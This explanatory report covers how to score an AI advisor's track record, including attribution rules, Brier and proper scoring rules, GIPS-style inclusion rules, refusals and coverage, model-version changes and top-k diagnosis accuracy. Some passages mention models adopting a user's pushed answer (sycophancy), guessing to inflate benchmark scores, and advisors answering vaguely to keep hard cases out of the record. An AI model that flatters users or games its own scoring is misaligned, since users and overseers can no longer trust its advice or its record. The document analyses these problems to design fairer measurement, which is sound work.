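# Deciding what counts as an AI advisor's decision when building its track record

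## What a track record of advice contains

A track record of advice is a log of past recommendations and what happened after each one, summarized as a score. Weather forecasters and fund managers have been judged by such records for generations. AI assistants are newer to giving advice, and people usually judge them by benchmark scores, which come from set questions with known answers. The *advisor* is the AI system that gives a recommendation without carrying it out, and the *user* is the person or organisation that receives the advice and decides what to do.

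People already ask AI for plenty of advice that could be logged. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sorted about 639,000 conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that in roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over half of these were about health or careers. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. Only about three in ten adults had some or a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. With a good track record, both the people who use AI for advice and the people who doubt it could check whether they are making a mistake.

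### From a case to a score

Six steps lead from a user's question to an advisor's average score. A user describes a case, the advisor gives advice, and the user either follows it or does something else. Someone then observes an outcome. The record-keeper uses a formula to score the advice from the advice itself and the outcome, then averages the scores over many cases.

Decision theory has names for most of these parts. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines a decision problem by an uncertain *state* of the world, a *signal* that carries information about the state, an *action* that somebody chooses, and a *scoring rule* that scores the action once the state is known. An AI's advice is part of the signal, but the score is for the user's action. Whoever keeps the advisor's record has to convert the score for what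 the user did into a score for what the advisor recommended, and most of the difficulty comes from that step.

A single case is little evidence of how good an advisor is. Hullman and colleagues use the example of people who see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is the right decision if it was the best choice on the information available, even if it doesn't rain. Sound advice will sometimes precede a bad result too, and only an average over many cases lets the luck cancel out. Advice can also be judged before any outcome exists. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) describes a check on whether a recommended investment is admissible, regardless of whether it makes money. That is a useful filter, but it cannot show how often the advice turns out well.

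Everyday chats usually leave no record of what happens after the advice is given. Anthropic could study what people asked and what Claude answered, but the transcripts did not show how people acted afterwards or whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

### One conversation, four verdicts

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to repair an eight-year-old dishwasher that no longer drains. The assistant answers that a repair and a refurbished replacement are both sensible. It adds that the repair is worth it if the engineer quotes less than £150, and that a repaired machine has a 70% chance of running for another year. The user objects that a friend's repair lasted only a month, and the assistant now recommends a replacement. The engineer quotes £160, the user pays for the repair anyway, and a year later the dishwasher still works.

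The first answer is *partial advice* because it names two options and leaves the choice open. Advice that settles only part of a decision is also partial. The answer is *conditional advice* too, because the case for a repair applies only below £150. The switch to a replacement makes the advice as a whole *revised advice*, because the advisor changed it before anyone knew the outcome. Whether the advisor was right depends on what the record-keeper counts.

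| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The first answer counts, and any option in it can earn credit | Right: the user chose the repair and it held |
| The first answer counts, together with its condition | Void: the quote was above £150 |
| The last answer counts, and steering the user away from an option that works is an error | Wrong: the repair held |
| The last answer counts, but only if the user followed it | Not counted: the user bought no replacement |

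*Void* means that the record-keeper removes the case from the score because the advice's condition was not met. Each row of the table is an *attribution rule*, a rule that says which outcomes the record-keeper counts for or against which advice. All four rules have some merit, and they produce four different entries from one conversation whose outcome nobody disputes.

Forecasters who try to make their predictions checkable face a milder form of the same problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each year with predictions that name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and its human authors grade them publicly a year later. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were "partials", which were right in direction but missed some specific condition. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.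 For the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits and five partials, counting partials as half raises the rate from 20% to 45%. The report publishes both totals and tells readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

An AI advisor does not always recommend something specific in a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed with ChatGPT how to split a £97 lottery prize they might win between themselves and a malaria charity. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 63.9% of the chats, while human advisors in the same role did so in 33.3%.

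Those percentages bear on *coverage*, the share of all cases put to the advisor that enter its score:

coverage = cases scored ÷ cases put to the advisor

Scoring only definite amounts would cover about 64% of the model's conversations and 33% of the humans'. The two averages would then come from different selections of conversations, and that difference alone could produce a gap between them.

Two more terms concern the user's side. *Uptake* is whether the user's action follows the advice fully, in part or not at all. Partial uptake is common enough to need its own rule. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), about 28 to 40 percent of the difference between recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under an action that nobody took. For the dishwasher, it is the year the user would have had with a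 refurbished machine. The verdict "wrong" in the table depends on a guess about that year, because the replacement might have run just as well and cost less.

### The Brier score

One statement in the dishwasher conversation is easy to score, and that is the 70%. It comes with an event and a deadline, and it applied only if the user repaired the machine, which the user did. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the *Brier score* is

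(*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. The dishwasher lasted the year, so the advisor scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the dishwasher had broken down, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The formula goes back to Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, who worried in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters were "playing the system" by studying the verification formula instead of the weather. His version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives values twice as large as the formula above. The ten real forecasts he worked through averaged 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for an average of 0.21. The comparison matters because a Brier score is hard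 to interpret on its own. A score of 0.21 would be poor for these ten forecasts but respectable for a run of near coin-flips.

What Brier was after now goes by the name of a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probabilities under which honest reporting gives the best expected result. If the honest report is the only one that does so, the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list the Brier score among the strictly proper ones, and a little algebra shows why. Take a forecaster whose real estimate is 0.7 and who considers reporting some other number *x*. The expected score is

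0.7(*x* − 1)² + 0.3*x*² = (*x* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The right-hand side is smallest when *x* is 0.7. Reporting 100% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between *p* and *y*, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a bluff of 100%, and so would do better to bluff. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that right-or-wrong scoring is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. With the threshold at one half, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which deals with language models' forecasts of real events, similarly warns against using plain accuracy to measure probabilistic forecasts.

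To compare two forecasters, Waghmare and Ziegel average each one's scores over the same set of occasions and prefer the lower average. Using the same set matters a good deal for AI advice, where records can have gaps. A proper scoring rule removes the reward for misstating a recorded probability, but it doesn't correct for probabilities the advisor never stated or conversations the record-keeper left out. Much advice, such as "Buy a replacement", contains no probability at all. The record-keeper must then either ask the advisor for one or score the advice as right or wrong, which has the problems shown in the table above.

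### How a track record differs from a benchmark

A benchmark has questions and accepted answers that are fixed before the model is tested. Every question can count, and each answer can be graded without waiting to see what a user does with it or how things turn out. A track record is built from cases that users bring in their own words, and the outcomes are known later, if at all.

A model's answer to a direct question can differ greatly from the advice it gives in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries. In live chats where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. A benchmark built from the direct question would have misrepresented the advice those users received.

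Benchmarks that run over several turns also need a rule for which replies count. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models a question and then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. The models adopted the user's answer in 13.2% of conversations if only the last reply counts, and in 16.5% if any reply after the first push counts. On personal choices, the part of the test closest to everyday advice, the models ended up endorsing the user's option in 77.0% of conversations, so the score there could depend almost entirely on whether the first or last answer counts.

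Forecasting tests such as the one in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* fall between a benchmark and a track record. The organisers choose the questions, but nobody knows the answers when the questions are asked, so a model can't have memorised them. The tests still don't involve a user, which leaves out most of what makes advice hard to score.

### Reliability tracking

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "reliability tracking", a browser widget that would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. The proposal responds to the complaint that pundits who make bold, wrong predictions face no consequences and go on to make new ones. A visible record would restore the missing feedback and give people a reason to be careful. The software would collect a person's public statements, sample and date claims from them, and sort these into factual claims,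 predictions and promises. A language model would then score each claim against sources or later events, and the software would combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars.

For AI systems, the same document recommends something closer to a benchmark, a public set of tests that would apply proper scoring rules to stated probabilities and penalise hedging "that hides commitments". It recommends track records only for people, but its reasoning doesn't require this limit, and an assistant that advises millions of users seems an obvious candidate for one.

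Forethought discusses ambiguous statements only briefly. It says vague claims are very common, and its best guess is to score them with a weighted average across plausible interpretations. In the dishwasher case, the weights might be 0.5 for the reading on which the advisor was right, 0.3 for the one on which it was wrong and 0.2 for the one on which the case is void. The advisor then scores 0.5 if a void counts as zero, or 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 if it is excluded. Someone still has to choose the weights and decide how to treat the void, so the method still relies on an attribution rule, but a less visible one.

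A weighted average suits a sentence whose meaning is unclear. The assistant's sentences were clear enough, but it is unclear which of them to judge against the outcome. Forethought's proposal has no rule for lists of options, conditions, revisions or what the user did with the advice. That is understandable in a plan for rating pundits, whose predictions come true or fail without a user acting on them. To discourage gaming, the proposal includes "counter-metrics", such as tracking who deletes old statements.

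### What the record-keeper has to decide

Anyone who wants to keep such a record for an AI advisor needs answers to the following questions, preferably before the first outcome comes in:

1. Which conversations contain advice that belongs in the record, and does the record carry over when the developer replaces the model?
2. If the advice names several options or covers only part of the decision, what earns credit?
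3. What happens to the score when a condition fails, or when nobody can tell whether it held?
4. If the advisor changes its advice, which version counts?
5. What becomes of cases in which the user followed the advice in part or ignored it?
6. How much of the result is due to the advisor, when the user might have done the same thing unaided?
7. How far could lenient answers to these questions raise the score with no improvement in the advice?
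8. What must the record-keeper write down, and when, so that an outsider can check the result?

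## Which advice, and which version of the AI, the record covers

An *inclusion rule* determines which cases enter a track record. It sets the denominator of every rate in the record, so a new rule can change the score even if the advice stays the same. Suppose an assistant has advised on 1,000 household repairs and was right in 700 of them, but in only 150 of the 300 that involved boilers. If the record-keeper decides that boilers are a matter for a gas engineer and removes those cases, the success rate rises from 70% to 79% (550 out of 700).

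The record-keeper thought of a decent argument for leaving boilers out only after seeing the results. That is a problem because anyone can find a decent argument for dropping almost any bad batch of cases.

### How investment firms decide which accounts count

Fund managers face the same temptation, and their industry has the most developed answer to it. CFA Institute, a worldwide association of investment professionals, publishes the *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a voluntary code for calculating and presenting investment returns. The current text is the 2020 edition. A firm that adopts GIPS must apply it to the whole business and may not claim to comply "except for" some part.

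The central tool is the *composite*, a group of portfolios that the firm manages under a similar mandate or strategy. Its return is the average of the portfolios' returns, weighted by portfolio size. A firm has to give prospective clients the composite's results, so it can't show only one account that did well. CFA Institute says the aim is to stop firms from "cherry-picking their best performance".

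Several of the rules for composites have a direct counterpart for AI advice.

| Provision | What an investment firm must do | Counterpart for an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 3.A.2 | Include every fee-paying account over which it has discretion, and leave out accounts over which it has none | Include every case that fits a written definition |
| 3.A.6 | Never apply a changed definition to the past | Keep the old boiler cases, even if new ones stay out |
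| 3.A.9 | Keep closed accounts in the history | Keep the cases of people who stopped using the assistant |
| 3.A.12 | Define in advance how large a cash flow justifies removing an account | Define in advance what justifies removing a case |
| 4.A.5 | End the record if a composite loses all its accounts, and never join it to a later one | Show the periods before and after a gap separately |

The rule on closed accounts guards against the bias that arises when people who got bad results are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people repair an appliance on an assistant's advice, and 70 of the repairs last a year. Half of the 30 people whose repair failed close their accounts, as do 7 of the 70 whose repair held. Of the 78 people who remain, 63 had repairs that held, so counting only open accounts would raise the measured success rate from 70% to 81%.

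Under GIPS, a closed account counts up to the end of its last full measurement period, which works because a portfolio has a value on any date. Advice about a repair has only one outcome, a year later, so the same rule would drop everyone who left before then. It is better to record the 22 people who left as "outcome unknown". A reader can then see 63 successes, 15 failures and 22 unknowns, and work out that the true success rate is between 63% and 85%.

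GIPS also requires a firm to report the size of the composite and the total assets it manages alongside the returns, which gives the reader a rough measure of coverage. If a firm manages £2 billion and the composite with impressive returns holds £40 million, the reader can see that those returns cover 2% of the firm's assets.

### What is left for an AI that only advises

The term "discretion" in the first row of the table is used in GIPS to mean the firm's ability to carry out its own strategy in an account. An AI advisor has no such ability, because the user decides what to do. Applying the same test to AI would therefore exclude all of the advisor's cases from the composites.

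Under CFA Institute's GIPS standards, a firm that only advises some of its clients must leave those "advisory-only" assets out of its total and calculate performance only from assets it manages. It may publish the amount of money it advises on if it labels that amount separately. An assistant that advised a million savers could therefore report how much money they had, but it would have almost no performance record under GIPS. If a fund manager with discretion consulted the assistant and traded on its advice, the results would go into the manager's composite.

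A client who is free to ignore advice also affects the result, often more than the advisor does. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, most of the difference between recommendations did not carry over into people's portfolios. Judging the advisor by those portfolios would largely mean judging it by the participants' decisions.

Still, a rule that leaves out all advice is useless for judging advisors. An AI record can keep most of the GIPS rules if it replaces discretion with another condition of entry. The obvious one would be that the user asked what to do about something in a named field, such as household repairs. The record-keeper can apply that test on the day of the conversation, before anyone knows the outcome or whether the user followed the advice.

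The record could instead count only conversations in which the advisor recommends something. This is simpler because there is always something to score, but an advisor could keep hard cases out of its record by answering vaguely. Counting every request for advice would include all the chats in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, even those in which the advisor named no amount, and readers could see how often each advisor failed to commit to an answer.

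### The American rule on advertising past advice

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with advice more directly. Its *marketing rule*, adopted in December 2020, lets registered investment advisers mention specific past advice in advertisements if they present it in a fair and balanced way. The previous rule required fuller disclosure. An adviser could mention profitable past recommendations only if it listed all its recommendations from at least the past year or offered to supply the list.

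The newer wording is more flexible, but "fair and balanced" leaves a lot to judgment. The older approach of requiring a complete list suits an AI advisor well. Software can log every recommendation with almost no effort, so the practical objection that such a list is long and tedious to produce hardly applies.

The marketing rule also covers *extracted performance*, which is the result of part of a portfolio. That part can be one investment or a group of them, according to the law firm Foley's *Updated SEC Marketing Rule FAQ*. Until 19 March 2025, SEC staff guidance required advisers to show the return on each investment after fees. *SEC Staff Resolves Net Performance Issues in New Marketing Rule Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Dechert, reports that advisers may now show it before fees if the same advertisement prominently shows the whole portfolio's return both before and after fees. An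 AI developer could follow the same principle by putting an assistant's overall success rate beside its success rate on tax questions.

*Hypothetical performance* means results that no real portfolio of the adviser achieved, such as a test of a strategy on old market data. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has procedures to ensure they are relevant to the intended audience, and it must explain the assumptions and risks. Many of the results that might be claimed for an AI advisor are hypothetical. If a user ignores a recommendation to buy a fund, the fund's later return is a hypothetical result for that user. GIPS doesn't allow a firm to link hypothetical results to its actual performance, and a record of AI advice could similarly keep them in a separate column.

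*Predecessor performance* is a record that people earned at a previous firm. An adviser can advertise it if the people mainly responsible for the results now manage accounts at the new firm and those accounts are similar enough to the old ones. These conditions are relevant to whether an earlier version's record should count for a new version of a model.

According to Dechert's *Practical Takeaways from SEC's Latest Marketing FAQs*, the SEC staff's most recent guidance, posted on 15 January 2026, covers the fees advisers use in calculating returns and who may give testimonials. It doesn't address any of the issues above.

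### Refusals and "I don't know"

If users' requests determine what enters the record, the record-keeper has to decide how to treat the requests that the advisor declined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
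|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate across all questions, but the newer model is almost twice as accurate when only answered questions are counted. Each figure is misleading by itself. A wrong answer lowers the first no more than declining to answer does, and a model could score well on the second by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

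A penalty for wrong answers combines the two figures into one score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

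*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by following the instruction.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the newer model scores 22 − 26 = −4 per hundred questions and the older one 24 − 75 = −51. The older model gives 2 more right answers but 49 more wrong ones, so it leads only if the penalty is below 2/49 of a point. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above about 4%, and few people would want advice given with so little confidence.

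The newer model's score is still negative at this penalty, so it would have done better to answer nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) has a formula that shows when answering pays. If *risk* is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, then

score = coverage × (1 − risk − *t*)

The points here are (1 − *t*) times those in the scheme above, so every ranking at a given threshold stays the same. The score is positive only if the success rate on answered questions is above the threshold. The newer model's rate is 46%, so its score is positive at a threshold of 40% and negative at 50%. At a given success rate, higher coverage moves the score further from zero.

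Most AI tests do not use this kind of penalty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. When a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, guessing never scores lower than declining to answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that a model can expect to score 25% on the four-option benchmark MMLU by guessing at random. He proposes that tests record right, wrong and declined answers separately and publish how often models decline.

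Some newer tests do penalise errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions and told them to answer only when confident. Their index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. No model came close to doing that, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. Still, an index like this needs to be printed with each model's coverage, the share of questions it attempted, because a user choosing an advisor would have little use for one that never answers.

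Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, which is far greater for a question about a drug dose than for one about a dishwasher. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. They argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the test states it explicitly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their paper, published in *Nature*, calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations.

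In live use, the threshold would have to go into the advisor's standing instructions, since users don't attach marking schemes to their questions. Giving a refusal a score of zero is also harder to justify for advice than for a quiz. Someone with a broken dishwasher has to do something about it even if the assistant declines to help. The harm done by a refusal therefore depends on how well the user would have chosen alone, which varies from case to case.

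The record-keeper also has to recognise refusals, which can be hard. The reply "I can't tell you which to choose, but most people in your position would repair it" combines a refusal with something close to a recommendation. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) shows how much the method of identifying abstentions can affect a score. One of its scores relies on a grader's classification of each reply, while another counts a reply as an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase that signals abstention. For the open model OLMo 3 Final, at a threshold of 0.75, the two scores differed by 0.309 on a scale from −3 to 1. The difference in how abstentions were coded accounted for 0.273 of that gap.

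Ravikumar separates refusals due to a model's uncertainty from refusals required by its developer's policy, and would score only the first kind in a test of knowledge. A track record has to include both, because the user goes without advice either way. It can still list them separately, along with technical failures, so that readers can see why the advisor gave no answer.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presents results that the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the November 2026 midterms. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If, for illustration, 90% of the remaining answers were right in both languages, the success rate among answered questions would be the same, but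 a Spanish speaker would get a correct answer 61% of the time and an English speaker 77%.

Gardner also argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them at all. On that view, some of the Spanish refusals may have been the right response, especially if they directed the voter to an election office. A refusal rate can't show whether they were, but readers can't even consider the question if the record leaves refusals out.

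### When the model, the prompt or the interface changes

When an investment firm takes over another firm's team, CFA Institute lets it take over the team's track record as well if four conditions are met. Substantially all of the decision-makers must work at the new firm, their decision-making process must remain substantially intact and independent, the new firm must hold the supporting records, and the track record must have no gap. If only the last condition fails, the new firm may show the old results, but separately from the new ones.

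For an AI advisor, the trained model is the closest equivalent to the decision-makers. The decision-making process would include the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can use, such as web search, and the settings it runs with. A new model under an old product name is like a fund that keeps its name but replaces its managers, so under the GIPS conditions the new model starts a new record.

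A strict reading would also end the record whenever the developer rewrote the system prompt, which might be every few weeks. Each record would then contain fewer cases, making its estimate of the success rate less precise. With 400 scored cases and a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the same cases are split evenly among four versions, the margin for each is about 9 points, which is too wide to tell a good version from a mediocre one.

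The problem is worse when outcomes are slow. The dishwasher forecast took a year to resolve, and by then the developer may well have withdrawn the model that made it. GIPS calls for a firm to present at least five years of results, or all results since it began if it is younger, but a single version of an AI model rarely stays in service for close to five years.

Merging the versions solves the problem of having too few cases but can mislead people who use the product now. Suppose the old version was right in 630 of 900 cases and the new one in 50 of its first 100. The combined rate is 68%, but the version people now use was right only 50% of the time. Averaging the two percentages would give 60%, which is not the rate for either version or for the product as a whole. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids this mistake by pooling the counts instead of the rates. The combined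 rate is worth publishing as the product's record if each version's figures appear beside it. The record-keeper should also log every version that was in service, not just the best one.

Another way to fill the gap is to put old questions to the new model. If it recommends a repair wherever its predecessor did, the old outcomes are some evidence about its advice too. But this evidence is limited, because it concerns hypothetical performance. A stored conversation contains a user's reactions to the old model's words, and a live user might have reacted differently to the new model's. Asking the new model the question without the conversation is no more reliable, since direct answers differed from live chats in the lottery experiment.

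The same model may answer differently depending on the interface. Developers commonly offer a model both in an app for the public and through a developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send it questions. The app may come with its own system prompt, web search and safety filters, whereas customers of the developer interface often have to supply these themselves. Testers like the developer interface because they can send it thousands of questions automatically, but their results may differ from what the public sees in the app.

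Even within an app, an AI's answers can depend on who is asking, so there may be no single answer to test. For *AI and Elections* (2026), which examined answers to voters' questions, the States United Democracy Center sensibly used a free ChatGPT account and tested Google's AI both in a private browser window and with a browsing history.

The study for Innovating for the Public Good covered 151,872 answers from seven products. Gardner reports that, on voting questions in an October sample, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The product made more difference than the question did. But the announcement gives only product names, not the model versions, account types or interfaces the researchers used. The full methodology is due with a later report. Without those details, readers can't tell which version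 of Claude was wrong or outdated a third of the time, or whether a voter using the phone app would have gotten the same results.

The study includes three Google products: Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Merging them into one record for "Google's AI" would hide any differences between them. A separate record for each product is more useful to a voter, who uses one at a time. Each scored case should be labeled with the date, model version, system prompt, interface, enabled tools and language of the conversation. Readers can then regroup the cases later, for instance to check whether a fall in accuracy came with a new model or with a change in the app.

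The question of who owns a track record is most pressing when one company builds on another's model. A bank might buy access to a model, write its own system prompt and offer the result to customers as the bank's assistant. Under GIPS, a firm that hands part of its clients' money to a sub-advisor must still count that money among its own assets if it has discretion over the choice of sub-advisor. By the same reasoning, the assistant's record belongs to the bank, which chose the model and wrote the instructions. The model's developer can't use the bank's good results as evidence for its own app. If no customer has used the bank's assistant yet, the bank can't advertise it with the developer's record.

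## Advice that names several options or covers part of a decision

Once a case is in the record, the record-keeper has to decide which part of the advice could turn out right or wrong. This is simple if the advisor named only one option, but a reply that lists several can get full, partial or no credit depending on how it is scored.

Suppose the user with the broken dishwasher had first asked why it wouldn't drain. The assistant suggests a blocked filter (50% likely), a failed pump (30%) or a kinked hose (10%), and leaves 10% for anything else. The engineer finds that the pump has failed.

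| Scoring rule | Score for this list |
|---|---|
| Only the first option counts | 0 |
| Any option counts | 1 |
| A right answer among *k* options earns 1/*k* | 1/3 |
| Every option's probability counts, under the Brier score | 0.76 (lower is better) |

The last row uses Brier's original version of his score, which adds up the squared gaps for all the possibilities: 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.76. If the filter had been the cause, the score would have been 0.36.

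### How often a list is right by luck

*Top-k accuracy* is the share of cases in which at least one of the advisor's first *k* options is right. Adding options to the list can never lower it. If a dishwasher has one of ten equally likely faults, one random guess is right 10% of the time, three different random guesses include the fault 30% of the time, and a list of all ten always includes it.

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand audiovisual art, corrects for luck because its multiple-choice questions have different numbers of options. The same correction works for lists:

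adjusted score = (share right − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A random pick from *n* equally likely options is right with probability 1/*n*, and a random list of *k* of them includes the right answer with probability *k*/*n*. An advisor who lists three of ten options and includes the right answer 65% of the time has an adjusted score of (0.65 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.5. An advisor who names one of the ten and is right 55% of the time gets the same score, (0.55 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1).

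The formula is undefined when a list covers every option. If the user's only real choices are to repair the dishwasher or replace it, "both are sensible" is right by chance 100% of the time, so the adjusted score is zero divided by zero. Such a reply is close to a refusal because it rules nothing out.

Real options are seldom equally likely, so *k*/*n* often underestimates how well an advisor could do without skill. If filters, pumps and hoses cause 80% of drainage faults, an advisor could name those three every time, without reading the question, and be right 80% of the time. A fixed list of the most common answers is therefore a better baseline when someone knows how common each answer is.

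Some tests also accept more than one right answer. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a patient may have several true diagnoses, and a model succeeds if its list contains any of them. If two of ten possible answers are right, three different random guesses will include at least one right answer 53% of the time.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, tested on ten cases covering ten conditions. The system's first choice was right in eight cases, and its top three included the right answer in all ten. Random lists of three would include the right answer in three cases on average, so luck can't explain the top-three result, even in such a small test. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 72% to 100%.

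### Less credit for longer lists

Giving 1/*k* credit when a list of *k* options includes the right one removes the reward for padding. An advisor that names three random options out of ten includes the right one 30% of the time and then gets a third of a point, so it averages 0.1, the same as if it had made a single random guess. A user who picks at random from a list of *k* options that includes the right one has a 1/*k* chance of choosing it, so an advisor's average score under this rule equals the expected accuracy of a user who picks at random from its lists.

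A drawback of this rule is that a list never has a higher expected score than its most likely option alone, because the expected score is the average probability of the listed options. In the dishwasher example, the expected score is 0.5 for naming only the filter, (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4 for naming the filter and the pump, and 0.9/3 = 0.3 for naming all three. An advisor optimized for this score would always give a single answer, however unsure it was.

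*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) cites a proof that, under fairly general assumptions about betting, 1/*k* is the only score for a right answer among *k* options that has certain basic properties. But its own evaluation gives a right answer among two options between 0.65 and 0.8 points instead of 0.5. More credit seems fair, because a user who receives two options can see that the advisor is unsure and look further, while a user who receives one of them at random can't. If a right answer among two options earns 0.65 points, an assistant that names the filter and the pump, with an 80% chance that one is right, expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 points, slightly more than from naming the filter alone. At 0.65 points, adding a second option raises the expected score if it is more than about 54% as likely as the first, and at 0.8 points the threshold is 25%.

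*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) groups these rules into one family, in which the credit for a list that contains the right answer depends only on its length *s*. The credit can be 1 at any length, 1/*s*, or something in between such as 2/(1 + *s*), which gives two-thirds of a point for two options and half a point for three. Choosing a rule means deciding how much worse a longer list is for the user. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) describes the trade-off as one between a high chance of including the right answer and a list no longer than necessary.

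Probabilities make that choice unnecessary. An advisor that has no information about which of ten faults is present, and gives each 10%, gets a Brier score of 0.90. If it instead picks three at random and gives each a third, its expected score is worse, at 1.13. The probabilities, including one for "something else", have to add up to 100%, and only one option can be true. This suits diagnoses better than actions, since a repair and a replacement might both have worked. For actions, the advisor would have to state each option's own chance of success, and the record-keeper could score only the option the user took.

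### First choices and lists in medicine

Doctors themselves work with a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and studies of medical AI often publish both first-choice and top-*k* accuracy. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 difficult cases from a medical journal to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's first suggestion was right in 52% of cases, and the right diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 78.3%. The second figure rises to 97.9% if very close or potentially helpful suggestions also count.

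The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview outperforms doctors in diagnosing tricky medical cases, study finds* reported that the model "correctly diagnosed" 78.3% of cases and did even better on a set of 70, at 88.6%. The 88.6% also counts very close diagnoses, so much of the improvement may come from a more lenient scoring rule.

Two other studies show similar gaps. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* analysed lists of about ten diagnoses from three older models, and *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* compared two models' top three choices for brain tumours.

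| Model and cases | First choice right | Right answer on the list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 143 journal cases | 52% | 78.3% | 26 |
| GPT-4, 392 case reports, top ten | 54.6% | 86.7% | 32 |
| LLaMA2, the same case reports, top ten | 23.0% | 54.6% | 32 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 127 brain tumours, top three | 44.9% | 82.7% | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same tumours, top three | 50.4% | 85.0% | 35 |

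LLaMA2 with ten guesses scored 54.6%, the same as GPT-4 with one. A reader who saw the scores without the length of the lists would think a weak model was as good as a much stronger one. Only 7% of the 11,698 diagnoses on the three models' lists were correct.

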